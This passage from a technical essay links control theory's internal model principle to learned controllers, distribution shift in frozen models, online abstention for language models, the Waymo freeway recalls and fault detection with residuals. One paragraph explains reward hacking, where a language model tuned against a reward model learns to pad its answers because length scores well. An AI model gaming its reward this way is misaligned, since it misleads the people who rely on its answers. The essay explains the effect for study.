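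*Learning on the Fly* instead lets the weights change in flight. This 2025 system fits a network to the last two to five seconds of a quadrotor's motion, uses it to correct a simulator, and retrains the policy in that simulator every five seconds. The weights are then part of the controller's state, like the estimate p in the self-tuning oscillator. The system differs from a recurrent policy in that engineers wrote its update rule by hand, rather than producing it through training.

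Several designs train a network to estimate the disturbance. *DOB-Net* (2019) relies on the similarity between a common recurrent unit and a disturbance observer. Like such an observer, its network receives the previous action as well as the present state. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a recurrent network, frozen before the policy's training began, estimates the two horizontal components of the average wind at every step. A filter smooths the estimates over about three seconds before they enter the policy as 2 of its 23 inputs. The estimate follows the wind even though neither network learns in flight.

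*WAND* (2026) uses such an estimate to avoid obstacles as well as to cancel the disturbance. As a quadrotor flies among obstacles in wind, a network estimates the disturbance from the drone's recent motion. During training, the reward encourages the policy to keep more distance from obstacles in the direction of the estimated push. An integrator's stored value could serve this purpose only if another part of the controller could use it as information about the wind.

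Giving a controller memory doesn't ensure that training will use it well. In the experiments in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, adding memory had no effect beyond what adjusting the learning algorithm's lookahead parameter had already produced.

### Inferring the plant from history

Engineers often train a policy on many randomly varied versions of a plant, so that the real plant will probably resemble some of them. A memoryless policy then has to compromise, for example by avoiding an action that is dangerous for a heavy drone even when it is flying a light one that could do it safely. A policy with memory can infer which drone it is flying.

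To train such a policy, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained one recurrent network, with 2,084 parameters and 16 hidden state variables, to imitate all the teachers. The network never receives the drone's specifications, so to imitate the right teacher it has to infer the relevant properties from how the drone responds to its actions. During training, random external forces that the network could not observe also acted on the drones.

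With its weights fixed, the network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one small drone, its average tracking error on a fast figure of eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained only for that drone. When the experimenters rested a tool on a flying drone, the policy adjusted and the drone didn't stay below its target height. With a memoryless policy given the same inputs, the drone would generally have settled lower.

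Eschmann and colleagues also looked for the inferred properties in the hidden state by fitting a linear formula that predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 hidden variables. On held-out data, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation, and its estimates improved during a flight. This shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the policy acts on it. Changing those hidden variables directly and observing the effect on the motors would give stronger evidence that it does.

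The thrust-to-weight ratio is a property of the plant, and the internal model principle requires no model of the plant. The policy's success with the added weight suggests that it can also hold a constant correction, but the results outside the training range suggest that it doesn't do so as an integrator would. In training, the ratio was at most 5. In another simulator, with a drone whose ratio was about 12, the policy still flew stably but had a substantial error in height. When the experimenters limited the ratio to 5, tracking was excellent again. An exact integrator would have removed any constant part of that error at either ratio, as long as the loop was stable.

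Other departures from the training conditions did less harm. The policy flew a drone with a flexible frame and another with mismatched propellers, although it had trained only on drones with rigid frames and four identical propellers. It also flew for minutes at a time after training on five-second sequences. Delays caused more trouble. Some drones oscillated slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that the policy relied too heavily on velocity to identify the drone.

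### New disturbances

Tests in which the disturbance itself is new are harder to interpret. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) adds a learned compensator to a classical controller for a laboratory rig that rotates about one axis. After training, 100 simulations added a disturbance of the form

A[sin ωt + cos ωt + 0.2 sin ωt cos ωt]

with a random amplitude A and frequency ω in each run. The controller tracked its target well without retraining, and the compensator's output reproduced the disturbance's oscillation. But any feedback controller reduces sufficiently slow disturbances, and its output oscillates with them. To show that the compensator had learned a general model of sinusoids, one would need to see the error vanish at each frequency, rather than stay small on average.

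Building known structure into the policy is another way to prepare for new conditions. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) puts a PID controller inside the policy and uses the network to adjust its gains as conditions change. The combined controller followed its targets better than a fixed PID controller or an ordinary learned policy, particularly in operating regions outside the training data. It was also more robust to unobserved disturbances. The integrator's equation stays the same in an unfamiliar region, even if the network sets poor gains there.

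### Neural controllers with guarantees

Most guarantees for neural controllers concern stability rather than regulation. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes a family of recurrent policies that keep the loop stable for every setting of the weights, so a designer can train them with any reward and any algorithm. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) gives a formula that covers all stabilising controllers for a given system and no others, but notes that in many applications the main challenge is tracking particular classes of targets, which stability doesn't ensure.

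A common way to obtain such guarantees is internal model control, where the "internal model" is a model of the plant rather than of the disturbance. The controller runs this model alongside the real plant and subtracts the predicted output from the measured one. It passes the difference, which estimates the disturbance's effect, through an operator Q to produce the action. If the model is exact, the difference depends only on the disturbance, so no signal travels around the loop. If the plant is also stable, any stable Q, including a neural network, keeps the whole system stable.

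Francis and Wonham's kind of internal model reappears when the error has to be zero. Suppose everything has come to rest under a constant disturbance. Let g be the plant's output per unit of constant input, ĝ the model's value for g, q the steady gain of Q, and v the disturbance's effect on the output. Then

y = gu + v, u = −q(y − ĝu)

The second equation rearranges to (1 − qĝ)u = −qy. If qĝ = 1 and the loop is stable, the left side is zero, so y = 0 even if the model's value ĝ is wrong. Q and the model then together form an integrator. If training instead makes qĝ equal to 0.98, and the model is right, an error of 0.02v remains. A guarantee of stability holds for both values, so a designer who wants exact regulation has to build in qĝ = 1 separately.

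Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, divide control between two layers. A base controller brings the plant to the desired equilibrium and keeps inputs and outputs within their limits. A stable neural network in an internal model control arrangement then improves performance. Training can't undo the base controller's guarantees, even if it stops early. They tested the design on a simulated process that neutralises acidity.

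The recurrent networks in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2026) could help satisfy the condition on Q, because they always have an inverse, which recovers the input from the output. In both the network and its inverse, the effect of the starting state fades and small disturbances cause only limited errors. One of the paper's applications is internal model control. If such a network models the plant and its exact inverse serves as Q, the two cancel at steady state by construction, which is the nonlinear equivalent of qĝ = 1.

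A third group of designs starts from the control-theoretic internal model and uses data for the rest. *Data-driven Internal Model Control for Output Regulation* (2025) adds a model of the exosystem and its harmonics up to a chosen order, then computes a stabilising controller from recorded data. It notes that a nonlinear plant that is globally stable without outside signals may not achieve global regulation when they are present. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) uses the general filter from the previous section and learns its unknown output function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate.

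### Agents that can achieve many goals

Each policy discussed so far has one task, such as holding a position. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a different kind of necessity result, for agents that can achieve many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s' with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other.

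A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent must be competent at every goal up to that depth: its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every probability P, with an error of at most

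√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as an ideal one at goals of depth 401, the estimate is within 0.05 of P. For rare events, the error can be large relative to P. If P is 0.001, the same formula gives an error bound of about 0.003, three times P itself.

In the proof, the estimate comes from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a worn button opens a door with a probability of 0.7, which an experimenter wants to estimate without knowing it in advance. The agent must press the button ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It chooses whether to aim for the door opening at most r times or more than r times, and its first action reveals its choice. With r = 6, the second outcome has a probability of 0.65, so an ideal agent chooses it. With r = 7, the first has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. The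 switch shows that the typical number of openings is 7 out of 10. More presses would give a more precise estimate of the probability. With an imperfect agent, the switching point would be less exact but still detectable.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need these probabilities. To open the door immediately, it only has to pick the button most likely to work, whatever the exact probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this type gives no information about the probabilities.

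They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average performance remained good. This suggests the result doesn't require competence at every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that only partly observe their environment and shows that goals with just two alternatives are sufficient.

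The extracted model predicts what will happen after each action, and those predictions can be wrong, so the triviality objection to Conant and Ashby's theorem does not apply to it. It also differs from the internal model of control theory in almost every respect.

| | Francis and Wonham | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Zero error in one task, despite small changes in the plant | Good performance at many goals with several steps |
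| What the system must model | The exosystem, which it can't influence | How the environment responds to its actions |
| Accuracy | Exact | Approximate, improving with the depth of the goals |
| How to find the model | Hold the error at zero and watch the output | Offer choices between goals and watch the actions |

Neither theorem implies the other. An integral controller can hold a room at 20 degrees without a model of how the room responds to heat. An agent in the original setting of Richens and colleagues observes the whole state, so it never has to infer a hidden disturbance.

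In their theorem, the probabilities are a property of the trained policy as a whole and stay the same as long as its weights do, whereas an integrator's stored value changes with the disturbance. Since the theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, it guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. In 2024, Richens and Everitt had proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes which variables influence which. Competence at many goals in one environment doesn't require a causal model.

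## What follows for frozen models facing novel inputs

Classifiers and language models usually keep the same weights once they are in use, although almost every input they receive is new in some respect. An argument modelled on the internal model principle concludes that such a model must fail on events its training did not cover:

1. A system can succeed on a class of inputs only if it contains a model of the process that generates them.
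2. Training fixes the models that a frozen system contains.
3. The world produces inputs from outside the classes those models cover.
4. Therefore a frozen system fails on those inputs.

Even if the three premises are true, step 4 claims too much. The premises imply that the system cannot succeed on every member of a class it has no model of, but it may succeed on some. The memoryless policy in the previous section has no model of constants in general, yet it cancels the one constant that training happened to fit. Failure can also be partial. An integrator can't generate a sinusoid, but in the example plant it reduces the error from a slow sinusoid of frequency 0.1 by nine tenths.

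### Success without a model of the source

Premise 1 sounds like Francis and Wonham's theorem without its conditions, which include exact regulation and tolerance of small changes in the plant. Baltieri and colleagues describe the principle as a guide to a class of results that give sufficient conditions for an internal model in certain regulation problems. A task that doesn't meet those conditions may not need an internal model.

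Sorting often doesn't require a model of the process that produces the inputs. Suppose a machine separates plums weighing about 50 grams from apples weighing about 150 grams by treating anything above 100 grams as an apple. It contains a single number and no model of orchards, seasons or deliveries, but it sorts correctly whatever the order and proportions of the fruit. A classifier needs only the boundary between its possible answers, which can be much simpler than the process behind the inputs.

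Language models are a harder case because they are trained to predict text, and any information about how people come to write text helps them predict it. However, a language model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly may be very useful, whereas under asymptotic regulation a permanent error of any size is a failure.

The analogy with control fails most clearly because a frozen model receives no error signal. A thermostat measures the result of its own action, but a classifier that labels a wolf as a dog gets no sign that it was wrong. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) treats a change of domain as an unknown disturbance added to a recurrent network's inputs, which resembles a control problem, but in its equations the disturbance passes through the layers to the prediction and no measurement of the resulting error comes back. If a frozen model predicts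 2x and a faulty sensor adds 1 to x, the prediction is 2 too high for as long as the fault lasts. An integrator would remove this offset if it received the error, but nothing here measures it.

Some systems built on language models do have such a signal, because another program can check the answers, as a test suite checks code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives a formula for the simplest case. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts is

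1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed 95 per cent of the time, without any change to the weights. If p = 0, more attempts don't help. This calculation assumes independent attempts and a perfect checker, so the gain is smaller for a model that keeps making the same mistake.

### What fixed weights fix

Premise 2 is true of the weights, but a model's response to its present input also depends on the rest of its context, which changes during use. For example, the frozen policy described in the previous section can infer a drone's properties from its recent motion.

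*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) does something similar from outside the network. It uses a frozen world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. When conditions change and the predictions become less accurate, an estimator searches for the shift δ that best explains the errors. It minimises the sum of their squares, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The planner then compensates for the estimated shift. Five iterations were enough in every environment tested. For a shift that drifts, the same updates become a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity.

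For example, suppose someone has turned a robot's camera. A command that should move the arm 10 centimetres to the right now appears in the picture to move it 9.8 centimetres right and 1.7 centimetres up. A rotation of 10 degrees explains this, so the robot can rotate its later commands the other way. If the arm is also slipping by an amount that depends on its load, no rotation fully explains the motion, and some error remains. The frozen model can adapt only to shifts that δ can describe, just as the self-tuning oscillator could adapt to any constant frequency but not to a sum of two sinusoids.

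Fixed weights therefore limit the hypotheses available to a model, because each must correspond to some context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, so a context of that length can turn the model into at most 10^5000 different predictors. This limit is far too loose to identify a task that the model can't do. Nobody can write down a large language model's whole family of hypotheses in a line, as one can for the self-tuning oscillator.

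### New examples and new rules

In control theory, the modelled class contains every signal v that satisfies the exosystem's equation, Gv = 0, including signals nobody has tried. For example, a constant of an untried size obeys the same equation as the constants already tried.

Premise 3 blurs this distinction. If "outside the class" means "absent from the training data", the premise is true of almost every photograph and paragraph, but models handle many of these correctly because they have learned rules that extend beyond the examples. For instance, the frozen quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues flew real drones that were not among the 1,000 simulated ones it had trained on. If "outside the class" means "where the learned rule goes wrong", premise 3 assumes the conclusion. The argument needs a description of the class that doesn't depend on where the model succeeds or fails, and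 trained networks rarely have one as exact as Gv = 0.

The training data do not determine which rule a model learns. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a version of this for engineers who have recordings of a system under one range of conditions and must judge its stability under another. If more than a tolerated fraction of the new conditions lies outside the recorded range, there are two systems that behave identically in every recorded condition but require opposite verdicts. More recordings from the same range can't show which of the two systems the engineers have.

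A controlled experiment in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Networks learned from demonstrations to land a drone on a target. Of their 22 input numbers, 19 described the drone and its true goal, and three described a false goal irrelevant to the task. The horizontal positions of the two goals had a correlation of 0.9 in training but were uncorrelated in the test.

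Suppose a policy aims at a point a fraction c of the way from the true goal to the false one. If each goal's position has a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the mean squared miss is 2c²(1 − ρ). If ρ falls from 0.9 in training to 0 in the test, the mean squared miss rises tenfold, from 0.2c² to 2c². With c = 0.2, the root-mean-square miss rises from 0.09 to 0.28, so a flaw that was barely visible in training can become serious.

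| Training method | Landings, ordinary network | Landings, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 77.0% | 59.4% |
| With the proposed penalty | 88.4% | 76.6% |
| With a variant of the penalty | 34.3% | 68.0% |

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with a random one and gradually removing noise. Two other penalties did worse than plain imitation with both kinds of network. All these policies faced the same shift, and their input always included the true goal. The large differences between the rows therefore come from what the policies learned in training, and the best row shows that some of the failures could be avoided without learning during use.

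New inputs can also come from the training process, even when the world hasn't changed. Developers often tune a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the reward model learned from one set of answers, but stronger tuning produces answers unlike them. If people preferred long answers in the original comparisons because the short ones left out important qualifications, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher just for their length. The tuned model then produces padding that scores well but isn't useful.

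### A bound on the error after a shift

When does a low error in training imply a low error on a new distribution of inputs? The textbook's answer is "never 'always'", since it depends on how the two distributions are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made the dependence precise for classifiers that choose between two labels. Call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target. For every classifier h in a class H,

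ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The left side is the target error, the fraction of target inputs that h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the source error. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error for any single classifier in H. If λ is large, no classifier in H has low error on both domains.

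To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

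The fruit sorter illustrates these terms. Let H contain every rule of the form "anything above t grams is an apple", and suppose the training fruit was half plums and half apples, each within 10 grams of its typical weight. The frozen boundary of 100 grams then has zero source error.

| Target conditions | ½d | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, scale reads 50 g too high | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
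| Only apples, scale correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only plums, scale reads 100 g too high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row the bound is far too pessimistic, because the inputs changed in a way that didn't matter to this classifier. In the third row the bound is exact, and the machine gets every fruit wrong. The scale readings are the same in both rows, all near 150 grams. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled readings, but they need some correct labels to estimate λ.

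Estimating d from m unlabelled inputs per domain adds a further term to the bound,

4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The VC dimension v measures how flexible H is. It is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For the fruit sorter, v is 1, and at 95 per cent confidence the term is 0.19 with 10,000 readings and 0.02 with a million. A large network has a much larger v, so the formula can easily give a bound above 1, which is useless.

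The danger of a shift depends on d and λ, not on whether the weights are frozen, because the bound holds for every classifier in H, including one that somebody adjusts during use. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions about the two distributions a learner needs, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects the negative results. Many methods assume covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Even with a small λ, that assumption is not enough to guarantee low error on the new inputs. In the table's first row, boundaries of 100 and 125 grams are equally good on the training fruit, but only the 125-gram boundary works with the faulty scale.

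Covariate shift and a small d are not enough either. Suppose the even-numbered houses on a street get morning sun and the odd-numbered ones don't, and a classifier can only compare a house's number with some threshold. Any threshold splits the two sides of the street in almost the same proportions, so d is close to zero. A classifier trained on the even side predicts sun everywhere and is wrong about every house on the odd side.

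No guarantee therefore covers arbitrary shifts. The diagonal argument led to a similar conclusion for predictors, whether or not they keep learning. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the two alternatives, which are to assume that the shift preserves some structure or to let the system abstain. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) formalizes two kinds of abstention, in which a learner declines individual inputs or rejects an entire test set. A learner that may decline individual inputs can keep its error low on the inputs it answers, even under extreme shifts, but it may answer very few.

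### Changing the weights during use

If fixed weights limit what a model can do, one remedy is to let them change. In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. In continual learning, it keeps training on new examples as they arrive, and these are often labelled.

The fruit sorter's only "weight" is its boundary. Suppose the machine sets the boundary each day at the average of that day's readings. When the scale reads 50 grams too high, the average is 150 and the sorting is perfect, whereas the frozen machine misplaces a quarter of the fruit. However, on a day with only apples, the average is also 150, so the machine sends about half the apples to the plum crate, while the frozen machine would have made no mistakes.

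A better rule could tell these two days apart, because the readings form two clusters on one day and a single cluster on the other. But no rule that uses only the readings can sort correctly on both the apples-only day and the plums-only day with the faulty scale, since the readings are identical and the right answers are opposite. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) makes the general point for causal models that two different shifts can turn the same original distribution into the same new one, so observing the result does not always identify the shift. The integrator couldn't distinguish a weak heater from a cold day either, but the same correction worked in both cases.

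Right answers remove this ambiguity but create another problem. Suppose a model outputs w₁a + w₂b, where a and b describe the input. Its old task is to output 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, which it does with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A new task requires it to output 0 when a = 1 and b = 1. Training on the new example alone lowers both weights equally, until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The new answer is then right, but the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Alternating between old and new examples instead leads to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which satisfy both tasks. The usual remedy is therefore to keep some of the old data.

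A similar harm occurred more slowly in the Rohrs example, where adaptation destabilised a control loop that fixed gains would have kept stable. The quadrotor system in *Learning on the Fly* limits this risk by basing its updates on measured motion instead of the policy's own predictions.

A safer option is to leave the network alone and update something small around it. Suppose a language model reports its confidence in each answer, between 0 and 1, and declines to answer when the confidence is below a threshold q. After each question, the system applies

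q ← q + 0.01(E − 0.1)

where E is 1 if the model gave a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This is integral action on the error rate. Adding up all the changes in q shows that, after T questions, the number of wrong answers is 0.1T plus 100 times the total rise in q. But q can't rise much above 1, because beyond that point the model declines everything and q falls again. If q starts at 0, wrong answers therefore make up at most 10.4 per cent of 30,000 questions, whatever the questions are and however they change.

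The rule avoids the impossibility results because it receives feedback and may decline to answer. It guarantees few wrong answers without guaranteeing many right ones. For example, a model that was always wrong and always certain would meet the target by declining nine questions in ten.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests a more sophisticated method of this type on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4. Some streams of 30,000 questions alternated between two general-knowledge collections or moved gradually from one to the other, while other streams switched between general knowledge and medical examination questions. The method kept its measure of risk close to the target of 0.10 when questions shifted to or from medicine, but it became less efficient when they shifted to medicine. Such a method needs feedback on answers while the system is in use, and for many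 real questions nobody provides it promptly.

### The driverless cars in the closed lanes

People can also supply the feedback, though more slowly. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

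Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. From 16 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the recall filing, explains that Waymo then narrowed the conditions for freeway driving.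 Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, and Waymo tightened the limits over the next two days.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the failures had recurred after the corrections that followed the May incidents (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban remains until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November and was still working on the software remedy at the end of the month.

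These events form an outer feedback loop. The regulated error is the number of cars in closed lanes, and the company and the state together act as the controller. They can restrict freeway use or revise the software. Restricting freeway use works within a day and does not require understanding the cause, but it prevents the failures by withdrawing the service. Revising the software takes weeks, and its effect lasts after the failures stop, somewhat as an integrator's stored value does. The comparison is loose because an integrator keeps adjusting until the error is exactly zero, while the June revision was a single, evidently incomplete guess at a remedy.

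The case only partly fits the argument at the start of this section. Construction zones are common, and some of these closures were planned in advance, so they were hardly events from an unknown class. The first filing also says that the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the second explanation is right, a car could have detected the closure correctly and still driven into it. The filing doesn't separate learned weights from other code, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from a network.

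The second recall of 19 November is closer to the internal model principle. A car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that the system hadn't reliably kept the officer's instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. The car needed to hold the instruction as an integrator holds its output when its input goes to zero. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November.

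There is also strong evidence that frozen models can handle novel inputs. A driving system whose software stays fixed between updates constantly faces new situations, because no two journeys are the same. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives Waymo's own figures of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. A system that failed whenever its training didn't contain the exact situation could not have this record. But an average over all journeys can improve while one type of situation keeps causing problems, which is why the state looked at construction zones separately.

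An outer loop can also make a correction that doesn't work. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had already updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that update had failed, since most of the violations it was investigating came after the update.

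Like any error feedback, this loop acts only after something has gone wrong. The eleven closed-lane incidents of the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, and the company and the state could still learn from them. They would have learned the same thing from a car hitting a road crew at freeway speed, but too late to protect that crew.

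## Detecting that the model no longer fits

A controller can often detect a disturbance that it can't cancel, because detection requires only a model of normal operation that is accurate enough to show when something has changed. Exact cancellation requires a model of the disturbance itself. If the controller raises an alarm before any damage occurs, another controller or a person has time to act.

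### Residuals and cumulative sums

A residual is the measured output minus a model's predicted output. It differs from the regulated error. Just after someone turns a thermostat up by five degrees, the regulated error is large, but the residual is small if the model correctly predicts how the room will warm.

Noise leaves some residual even when the model is right. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compute the predictions with a Kalman filter. If the plant is linear and the model is exact, the residuals average zero and have a known covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they usually vary, separately and together. A single number then measures how unusual a set of residuals r is:

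z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

With one sensor, z is the squared residual divided by the residual's variance. With m sensors, z averages m. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single value of z exceeds a threshold, but it easily misses a small, persistent shift.

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. With r now standing for one sensor's residual in standard deviations, the update after each reading is

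S ← max(0, S + r − k)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. In normal operation, subtracting k pulls the sum down towards zero. If the average residual rises above k, the sum climbs. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. After seven normal readings, the sum is 0.14. The average then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations.

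| Reading after the change | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth reading, although no residual comes near three standard deviations, the usual limit for testing readings one at a time. The sum is less reliable for estimating when the change happened. A common rule places the change just after the sum was last zero, which is six readings too early in these data.

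### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones later. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of readings between false alarms:

N ≈ [e^(2ka) − 2ka − 1] / (2k²), where a = h + 1.166

If the average residual shifts by δ, replacing k with k − δ in the fraction gives the average delay before the alarm. The table uses k = 0.5 and a one-sided test, with shifts in standard deviations.

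| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.225 | 50 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 3.502 | 200 | 7.4 | 56 |
| 5.071 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 148 |

False alarms become twenty times rarer from the first row to the last, while the delay for the larger shift only doubles. The delay for the smaller shift, which is less than k, grows almost sevenfold. With one reading a minute, the last row still corresponds to a false alarm about every 17 hours.

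A more sophisticated test can't avoid this trade-off. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that for a shift of known size δ, the cumulative sum with k = δ/2 has the shortest delay of any test with the same rate of false alarms. A test of single readings catches a large shift of three standard deviations slightly sooner, so engineers often run both tests together.

These figures assume that successive readings are independent. In Bourazas's example, a test designed to run 200 readings between false alarms runs only 38 when half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next. Modelling that dependence and applying the test to the residuals corrects the problem, because the residuals are nearly independent.

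The predictor can also be a trained network. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) uses recurrent networks to predict an engine's sensor readings and applies cumulative-sum tests to the residuals. Small faults that were hard to see in single samples became detectable as the sums grew.

### Disturbances that stay hidden

A disturbance may be hard to detect because it resembles noise. Suppose the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1, and a coin flip adds or subtracts 0.1 at every step. The average stays at zero and the variance rises by 1 per cent. About 180,000 readings are needed for that rise to be three times the standard error of the measured variance.

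A disturbance can also look like a signal that the model already allows for. The disturbance observer described earlier attributes any constant discrepancy to a constant disturbance, so its residual returns to zero after the heater weakens. An engineer could monitor the estimated disturbance instead, but a cold day would change it in the same way. A test signal can distinguish a weak heater from a cold day. If a brief increase in heating warms the room by only 80 per cent of the expected amount, the heater is at fault.

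Someone who falsifies sensor readings can choose errors that the detector will miss. If the attacker can calculate the residual, a test with a limit of three standard deviations allows a permanent offset of 2.9 standard deviations. A two-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.5 allows a permanent offset of only 0.5 standard deviations.

Other disturbances act on something the sensors don't reveal, like the draught in the bedroom when the thermostat is in the hall. Adding sensors doesn't always help. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives an example with three states and two measurements:

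x₁' = −3x₁ + x₂ + d

x₂' = −3x₂ + x₃ + d

x₃' = x₁ − 3x₃ + d

y₁ = d − x₁, y₂ = x₁ − x₂

If every state starts at 1 and d = e^(−t), then all three states equal e^(−t) and both measurements stay at zero. A plant at rest with no disturbance would give the same measurements, so no detector can tell the two cases apart.

In this plant the hidden motion dies away. If each −3 were −1, a disturbance of e^t would make every state grow without limit while both measurements stayed at zero. Such a disturbance must follow a particular curve, so it is unlikely to arise by chance. *Data-Driven Robust Receding Horizon Fault Estimation* (2015) shows for discrete-time systems that the plant's zeros determine these hidden signals. Measuring x₃ directly would expose the motion here.

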